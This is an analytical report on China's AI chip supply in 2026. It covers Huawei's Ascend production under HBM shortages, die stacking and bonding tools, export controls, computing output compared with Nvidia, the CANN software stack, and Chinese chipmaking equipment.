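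Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million GB of stockpiled memory left at the start of 2026. At 16 GB per stack, the full stockpile held 208 million GB, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of it, or 166 million GB. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If a fifth of the packages failed and their memory was lost, this production used up 122 million GB. The remaining memory would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected the shortage to start by the end of 2025.

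Smuggling added to this supply, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled memory at enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, but calls this highly speculative. It bases the estimate on unusual increases in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, which it converts into memory at an assumed $15 per GB. Reuters' sources reported that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the distributors charged that much, the same revenue would represent much less memory. But the estimate excludes any HBM that came through other companies, so the total could also be higher.

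The shortage has also made Chinese chips more expensive. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, instead of 300,000. That comparison depends on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity.

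### Two kinds of memory for the Ascend 950

Running a language model involves two stages with very different hardware requirements. The chip first processes the user's prompt, a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode.

Suppose an Ascend 950 runs a model with 40 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To generate one token, the chip has to read all 40 GB from memory. This takes 10 milliseconds on the 950DT, at 4 terabytes per second, and 25 milliseconds on the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes per second. The calculations need about two operations per parameter and take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's specified speed. With a single user, the logic die would be idle more than 99% of the time.

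Serving many users at once reduces the memory reads needed per token, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each user. But it also has to read the stored intermediate results of every user's conversation, which grow as the conversation gets longer, so memory bandwidth remains important.

In prefill, all the tokens are available in advance, so the chip can process them together. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the calculations take at least 0.8 seconds, while the 950PR can read the parameters once in 0.025 seconds, so slower memory makes little difference.

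Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but only half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the kind that phones use, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph supports this, because the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Dividing the work between two versions partly addresses that objection, although a data centre then has to pass intermediate results from one group of chips to the other.

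Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 show how little of Huawei's production depends on Chinese HBM:

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The 910C figure includes the 150,000 chips' worth of stockpile that smuggling left unused in 2025.

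Epoch AI concludes from Huawei's specifications that the 96 GB version of the 950DT probably uses HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, which are easier for CXMT to make. Huawei lists both the 96 GB and 144 GB versions with four stacks and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A 144 GB version with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 terabytes per second.

Its successor, the Ascend 960DT, will have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report on Huawei's plans. In September, 董's *华为全联接大ха* ("Huawei Connect", 2026) reported that Huawei had brought the launch forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Eight twelve-layer HBM3E stacks, running close to the standard's top speed, would match the 960DT's specifications. CXMT's samples reportedly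 fall short of that speed, and each 960DT will use three times as much memory as a 96 GB 950DT, so an early launch may not mean large volumes unless Huawei has another supplier.

### Joining more dies

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into each square millimetre, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

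Adding parts makes a package more likely to fail. If attaching each part succeeds 98% of the time, then 89% of packages with two logic dies and four HBM stacks will work. Doubling the number of parts lowers this to 78%, and each failed package wastes twice as much silicon. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have lost about 1.5 million HBM stacks in failed packages by the end of 2025.

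Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies for CXMT's HBM. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) still described China's access to both advanced packaging and HBM as severely constrained.

Hybrid bonding is a newer way to join dies. Microbumps are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of a fast circuit. In hybrid bonding, a factory polishes two surfaces until they are extremely flat, aligns their copper pads and presses the surfaces together. Heating then makes the copper expand and fuse. Without solder, the pads can be much smaller and closer together, which allows many more connections and uses less energy for each signal.

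A factory can bond two whole wafers, which is fast but pairs some good dies with bad ones. It can also test and cut out the dies first, then bond only the good ones to a second wafer, which takes longer. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory. That is easier than bonding logic, because memory produces less heat and tolerates more defects.

### LogicFolding on a phone chip

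Huawei wants to use hybrid bonding to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Splitting a circuit between two layers fits more transistors into each square millimetre of the package and replaces some long horizontal wires with short vertical ones. Signals arrive sooner, so the chip can run faster or do the same work at a lower voltage.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a folding phone in September 2026. It has two dies of about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report on the first photographs of the dies. According to a teardown Bùi describes, the upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and the lower one holds cache (fast memory for data in immediate use) and the circuits for outside connections. SMIC appears to make the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2. About 80,000 vias pass through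 the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

How much logic Huawei has stacked is debatable because the lower die is mostly cache and connections, a point Downing (2026) raises in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. AMD has sold processors with a separate cache die for years. Huawei's design goes further because its major blocks span both dies and its vertical connections are much denser, but it does not yet stack two full layers of hot computing circuits.

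Huawei claims a 55% increase in transistor density and power reductions of 66% for the AI processor, 58% for the graphics processor and 41% for the fastest general-purpose cores, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026). The density figure, 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both gives 119 million. The two dies together also use about twice as much silicon as an earlier Kirin's single 122 mm² die. Stacking can therefore improve a chip, but it does not help SMIC make more chips from the same number of wafers.

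Huawei's 155 million is also well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner gave for N+3. Huawei seems to count transistors differently, so its figures are hard to compare with TSMC's.

The 41% power saving also needs careful interpretation, because Huawei ran the new cores at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old ones at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A circuit's power is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would save 39%. The saving can be credited to stacking if the new cores do the same work at the lower settings, as Huawei claims. Huawei also reports a 13% higher top speed, but at 1.1 volts, so users cannot get both benefits at once.

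### From phones to AI chips

Epoch AI expects the Ascend 990 in 2030 to be the first AI chip with LogicFolding. Until then, Huawei will improve the process on phone chips. It plans to increase their density by about 5% a year, to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, and then to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at Huawei's 2025 density would hold 310 million, so the 2031 target requires more layers, denser circuits or both. Huawei describes its 2031 goal as the density of a 1.4 nm process. Nvidia's Feynman chips should arrive in 2028 with stacked dies from a 1.6 nm process.

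Stacking makes the low yield of large dies worse. If 70% of phone dies are good, about half of all stacks of two would contain two good dies. At the same defect density, this share falls to 12% for the 400 mm² dies of the Ascend 950 and to less than 2% for 800 mm² dies, not counting bonding failures. Testing dies before stacking them would avoid most of this waste, but half of a folded circuit is hard to test without the other half. The phone chip may still be difficult to make in quantity. An analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects a low packaging yield, because Huawei uses the chip only in its more expensive Mate 90 models.

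Heat is also a much bigger problem in AI chips. A 121 mm² phone chip that draws 10 watts produces about 0.08 watts of heat per square millimetre. An AI chip that draws 600 watts and has 800 mm² of logic produces about nine times as much per square millimetre, and folding that logic into two layers on half the area would double the figure. Heat from the layer farther from the cooler would also have to pass through the other layer. The research firm Bernstein, which called the phone chip an underestimated breakthrough, still lists heat and yield as unsolved problems for mass production.

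Adding logic to a chip also increases the data it needs from memory. Connections to HBM run through the edges of the logic die, and doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Stacking logic makes this mismatch worse because it adds logic without adding edge. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole surface.

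### Bonding tools that China can still buy

Epoch AI's review of the main tools shows that export controls leave most of the bonding process open:

| Step | Leading suppliers | Export controls on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding two wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
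| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Polishing machines for hybrid bonding are also mostly outside the controls, but an American supplier may still need a licence to sell an uncontrolled tool to a blacklisted company such as Huawei.

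The controls on via equipment matter most for HBM and for chips with three or more layers. Two dies can be bonded face to face, with their wiring touching, but a third has to connect through vias in the back of one of them. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy advanced via equipment for HBM from Japan. The newest Korean bonding machines for HBM3 are off limits, but older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost.

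Chinese demand for bonding tools seems to be rising. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of machines that bond dies to wafers, grew from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so not all of that growth came from hybrid bonding. China's Naura introduced its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

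## How much AI computing power China produces

Memory largely determines how many AI chips Huawei can finish. The computing power they provide also depends on their speed, so analysts compare Huawei with Nvidia in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of one chip / speed of an H100)

### Huawei's output in 2026

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Both versions of the Ascend 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion, so each counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents. The older 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Epoch's published total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 H100-equivalents.

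| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. They average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be nearly seven times as fast. Huawei would therefore produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

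### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also gives a much lower figure that counts only chips with HBM from CXMT and XMC. On that count, China's output is around 1% of Nvidia's or less through 2028. In 2026, it consists of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028, it could equal about 1 million H100s, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

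The lower figure excludes all chips with foreign memory. It also excludes the 950PR, which has no HBM but probably has Chinese memory, so it underestimates what China can make by itself. The 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, provided that SMIC makes all their logic dies.

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and the chips with Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, the factors are 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. As CXMT makes more memory, slow chips become nearly as large a handicap as the shortage.

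Extra memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also tried an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese DRAM production grows to 2 million wafers a month and 30% of it goes to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

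### Why the estimates differ

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, put China's production for that year at 200,000 AI chips. Patel and colleagues called that number far too low and forecast 805,000 from Huawei alone. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies instead of chips can make production look twice as large.

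In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire analyzed a median case and a high case. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argues for keeping the controls.

| Estimate | Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | not given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
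| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | about 300,000 | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The high case for 2025 almost matches a number that Patel and colleagues published three months before McGuire described that case as double the highest public estimate. McGuire credits them with a forecast of 200,000–300,000 chips for 2025, but that is close to what they predicted for 2026.

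Estimates vary partly because they multiply several uncertain numbers. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire offered two sets of assumptions. In the generous one, 30% of logic dies and 75% of packages work, and half of the advanced wafers go to AI chips. In the other, the figures are 10%, 50% and 25%. Neither set is absurd, but the first gives nine times as many chips from the same factory. Estimates also depend on how they treat foreign parts, because many of the chips sold in 2025 contained dies that TSMC had made for Huawei.

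Later sales data favour the higher estimates. The market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei therefore shipped more chips in half of 2025 than the Commerce Department expected from all of China in the full year. The department's number could still be roughly right if it covered only chips with Chinese-made dies, but it understated how many chips Huawei could sell.

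Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were also about twice what Patel and colleagues had predicted for the whole year, probably because the foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected and the 950PR doesn't need foreign HBM.

To reach Epoch AI's 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of 2026. It could make most of these without speeding up production. At a steady rate, the 950PR and the 910C would account for 590,000 chips in each half of the year, very close to IDC's count for the first half. The other 320,000 chips, the 950DTs, are less certain because Huawei planned to launch them only in the fourth quarter. If they all slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.2 million chips and 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

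Huawei's finances are less informative because, without reliable chip prices, its revenue is consistent with a wide range of volumes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report from the spring that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. That would be $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. But Huawei based the forecast on existing orders for the 950PR, and $12 billion for 750,000 of those would be $16,000 each.

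SMIC's record third quarter does not change the estimates either, because the company doesn't report how many AI dies it makes. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028. That suggests SMIC's customers will not easily get more wafers soon.

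The dispute over chip numbers has a limited effect on the comparison with Nvidia. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, compared with 2% in the median case, which assumes half as many chips. Both shares halve by 2027 because McGuire expects Nvidia's chips to improve much faster.

### Other Chinese chip designers

Huawei is only part of Chinese production. IDC's percentages for the first half of 2026 imply a market of about 2 million chips, which gives these approximate numbers:

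| Company | Share of chips shipped in China | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, but many of their chips are probably weaker. McGuire puts the performance of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of that of Nvidia's A100, which is about a quarter of an H100's. If all four companies' chips were that fast, they would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents a year to Huawei's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which implies that the other designers add 220,000. China would then produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents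 in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

But other American companies also design AI chips. McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 AI chips had about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's. If that ratio holds in 2026, including Google in the American total brings China's share back below 4%.

China's share of its own market looks much more impressive. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese designers held more than half of that market. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claimed that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu used Huawei's own data, but IDC still put Nvidia slightly ahead in the first half of the year.

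Part of Huawei's gain in market share came from Nvidia's decline. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. The shares are also a poor measure of computing power, because a deliberately weakened export model and a top Blackwell chip each count as one chip. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out.

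### Huawei's roadmap and Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, the format in which new chips are fastest. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many. Nvidia's Rubin should reach 35,000 trillion, so Epoch AI expected the gap to widen to 17.5 times in 2027.

That forecast compares Rubin with the Ascend 950, because Huawei had scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward by three quarters. If the chip arrives on time and doubles the 950's speed, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip, which is half the gap Epoch AI predicted for most of 2027.

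The earlier launch may not increase Huawei's total output. A 960DT has twice the computing power of the smaller 950DT but needs three times as much HBM. If CXMT can supply enough HBM for 300,000 of the smaller chips, that is enough for only 100,000 960DTs, which together have two-thirds as much computing power. Customers might still prefer the 960DT because they would need fewer chips and fewer connections between them. But as long as HBM supply limits production, switching to the new chip faster would reduce Huawei's output in H100-equivalents.

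The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei three to four years behind through 2030. Nvidia can also miss its dates. Recent reports suggest that its denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028, and Nvidia is considering versions of the chip with less memory because HBM is scarce and expensive.

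### What the measure leaves out

H100-equivalents are a reasonable way to add up the computing power of different chips, but they can misrank chips for a particular job. The Ascend 950 is about a third slower than the 910C by this measure, which McGuire took as a possible sign of trouble in Huawei's factories. But the 950 is faster for a model in an 8-bit floating-point format. It runs such a model at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, while the 910C has to use a 16-bit format, at about 780 trillion.

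Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which is a more relevant measure than computing power for the decode stage of running a model. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DTs with Chinese HBM will provide 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's 2026 output, compared with 0.5% as much computing power. The rest of Huawei's chips together have about three times as much bandwidth as those 950DTs, so Huawei's full 2026 production will have 5% to 6% as much as Nvidia's.

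Huawei's disadvantage is also smaller per dollar. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT may now offer less bandwidth per dollar than the B300, because Huawei has raised its price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

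### Linking thousands of chips

Eric Xu told China Daily that Huawei's individual chips lag behind Nvidia's because Huawei cannot use TSMC, but that its networking experience lets it build the world's most powerful systems.

| System | Chips | Data each chip can send per second | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB | on sale |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB | second half of 2026 |
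| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB | 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB | on sale |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB | fourth quarter of 2027 |

On paper, one Atlas 950 SuperPoD has as much computing power as about 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each. How much of that power a customer can use depends on the network. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to any of the others at full speed at the same time. The chips in a CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, but their full speed is lower.

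Chips in Huawei's SuperPoD may not be able to communicate at full speed across the whole system. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic. The 1 terabyte per second in the table is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, so outsiders can't calculate the slowdown. Nvidia's chips also slow down when they communicate beyond their own rack, to about a ninth of the speed inside it.

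Huawei's design suits work that splits into many fairly independent parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more total memory and leaves less work for each chip. The weaker chips can perform well together if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, but many of them will sit idle if every chip has to exchange large amounts of data with distant ones. The optical links that a large system needs also use more power and fail more often than copper cables within a rack.

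Huawei's total computing power is limited by how many chips it makes, however well it links them. All 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. Huawei has also announced an Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Reaching the total speed that Converge Digest reports for it would take about 520,000 Ascend 950s, nearly half of that forecast. McGuire assumed that Huawei could link its chips with no loss of performance, so better networking wouldn't raise the low shares in that analysis.

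### CANN and DeepSeek

CANN is the software that lets AI programs run on Ascend chips. It turns a model's operations into instructions for the chip, manages memory and coordinates transfers between chips. Huawei released it in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent.

Software can greatly affect how much output a chip produces. SemiAnalysis ran a model on the same type of Nvidia rack with two programs for serving users. At a similar response speed, one program generated 1,920 tokens per second on each chip and the other generated 9,228. Differences between Huawei's and Nvidia's software could therefore matter as much as differences between their chips.

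The best-known evidence on Huawei's software comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire, although its specifications suggest about 80%. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips delivered a quarter less computing power than their specifications suggest, and Nvidia's had no such shortfall, Huawei's share would fall from 3.8% to just under 3%.

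DeepSeek has had more success running models on Ascend chips than training them. It has since released a model tailored to Huawei's hardware and plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for the year. Leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still train mostly on Nvidia chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks, so a software fault or a slow connection can hold up all of them. A company can run a finished model on many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working.

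Huawei is trying to make its chips easier to program. The Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascend chips did not. In 2026, Huawei announced that it had made all of its CANN software open source and that CANN works with popular tools such as PyTorch. Outside developers can now find and fix problems themselves. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which Chinese labs expose weaknesses in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more labs. The shortage of Nvidia chips gives the labs a strong reason to take part.

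But improvements to CANN do little for other Chinese chips, because each designer has its own software. An executive at the chip startup Moore Threads complained that adapting programs to every company's tools costs developers too much, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The Chinese industry is working on a common approach that would let the same code run on all domestic chips. Moore Threads would benefit more from this than Huawei, which already has the most users.

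## China's own chipmaking machines

SMIC and CXMT can keep raising their output only if they get more machines, and most of the machines they buy are foreign. Chinese equipment makers are growing quickly, but estimates of their market share vary. The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, put the domestic share at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 (van Gerven 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). *China Semicap*, a Bernstein study by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), estimated 21%, and Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23%.

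Bernstein measures the share by sales value. Chinese makers sold about $11 billion of equipment in a market of nearly $50 billion. The association may count machines instead, which would give a higher figure because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper. The table combines these estimates for 2025 with those in Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*.

| Class | Main Chinese makers | Bernstein | Yole | Industry association |
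|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | low single digits | under 5% | 18% |
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | 31% | over 30% | over 40% |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 27% | over 30% | over 40% |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | not given | over 30% | not given |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | not given | over 30%, with etching | not given |
| Ion implantation | Naura and others | 13% | about 12% | not given |
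| Measurement and inspection | Skyverse, Jingce | 10% | about 12% | 25% |

The association's 18% for lithography consists mostly of machines for packaging and older chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

### From etching to bonding

AMEC and Naura each make nearly half of the Chinese etching machines sold in China. Reports differ on how advanced these machines are. In February 2026, China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reported that 5 nm production lines use AMEC's machines. The same month, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) reported that SMIC was still testing AMEC's 14 nm equipment and that Naura was mass-producing machines for 28 nm. The reports could both be right, because factories approve a machine for one step at a time, and even a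 5 nm process includes many fairly easy etches.

Chinese factories still seem to prefer foreign machines for the difficult steps. Lam Research's revenue in China grew by 36% in 2025, while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20%. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to new demand from advanced logic factories, where Lam is strong.

Naura accounts for 65% of Chinese makers' sales of deposition machines. It reportedly also supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Chinese makers are much weaker in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and produces the even films that multipatterning needs for its spacers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world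 market for atomic layer deposition machines in 2024.

Polishing machines are easier to make. China's share of the world market for them jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it through Hwatsing, and both SMIC and CXMT are adopting its machines. Chinese makers' sales of cleaning machines grew by only 8% in 2025. But Chinese-owned companies have 35% of the small world market for machines that strip off used light-sensitive chemicals, mostly through Mattson, an American firm that a Beijing investor bought in 2016.

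China still depends heavily on imports for ion implantation and measurement machines. Naura recorded its first revenue from ion implantation machines in 2025 and immediately became the second-largest Chinese maker of them. Foreign companies still dominate the market for high-end measurement machines.

Piotech, which mainly makes deposition equipment, is expanding into hybrid bonding. China has lost world market share in more conventional bonding and packaging machines since 2019, according to CSET. Chinese companies have 69% of the world market for machines that test simple chips, but only 5% of the market for those that test complex processors.

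At a trade fair in March 2025, SiCarrier, a newer company in Shenzhen, showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing. The Financial Times has reported close business and technical ties between SiCarrier and Huawei. Huawei denies any affiliation (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

Chinese machines also contain foreign parts. Until October 2022, their makers could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. They can no longer do so legally.

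### Why lithography is the hardest class

An immersion DUV machine combines three technologies that are each very difficult to make.

The light comes from a laser that fires thousands of pulses per second. Its wavelength has to stay almost perfectly constant, because glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount and any spread blurs the pattern. The laser also has to run day and night. Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, dominate this market.

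The projection optics shrink the photomask's pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. They contain many large lenses, which the maker has to polish to within about a nanometre of the intended shape. Light passing through the lenses warms them and slightly changes their shape, so the machine has to correct for this as it works. Zeiss of Germany makes ASML's optics.

The wafer stage moves the wafer under the light. The machine prints one rectangle at a time, about a hundred per wafer, by sweeping a strip of light across the photomask while the wafer moves in the opposite direction. ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers per hour, or one every 11 seconds, which leaves about a tenth of a second for each rectangle. In that time the stage has to accelerate, hold a steady speed and reverse direction without leaving bubbles in the film of water. It also has to align each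 layer with the one below to within 2.5 nm, the width of about a dozen silicon atoms.

Multipatterning makes alignment even more important. In December 2025, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, won a government contract for a simpler machine with an alignment error of up to 15 nm. That is nearly the width of the finest wires on SMIC's newest process.

### Immersion machines in factory trials

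China now has its own immersion lithography machines, but they are still in trials. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a company spun out of SiCarrier. The newspaper compared the machine to an ASML model from 2008.

Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and started production, according to Potkin's July 2026 Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. It had delivered the first five by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

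In September, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarized a newer Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of the year. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the two plans probably overlap and should not be added together.

The machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Factories are testing them on simpler chips first. Neither company has published the machines' speed or accuracy.

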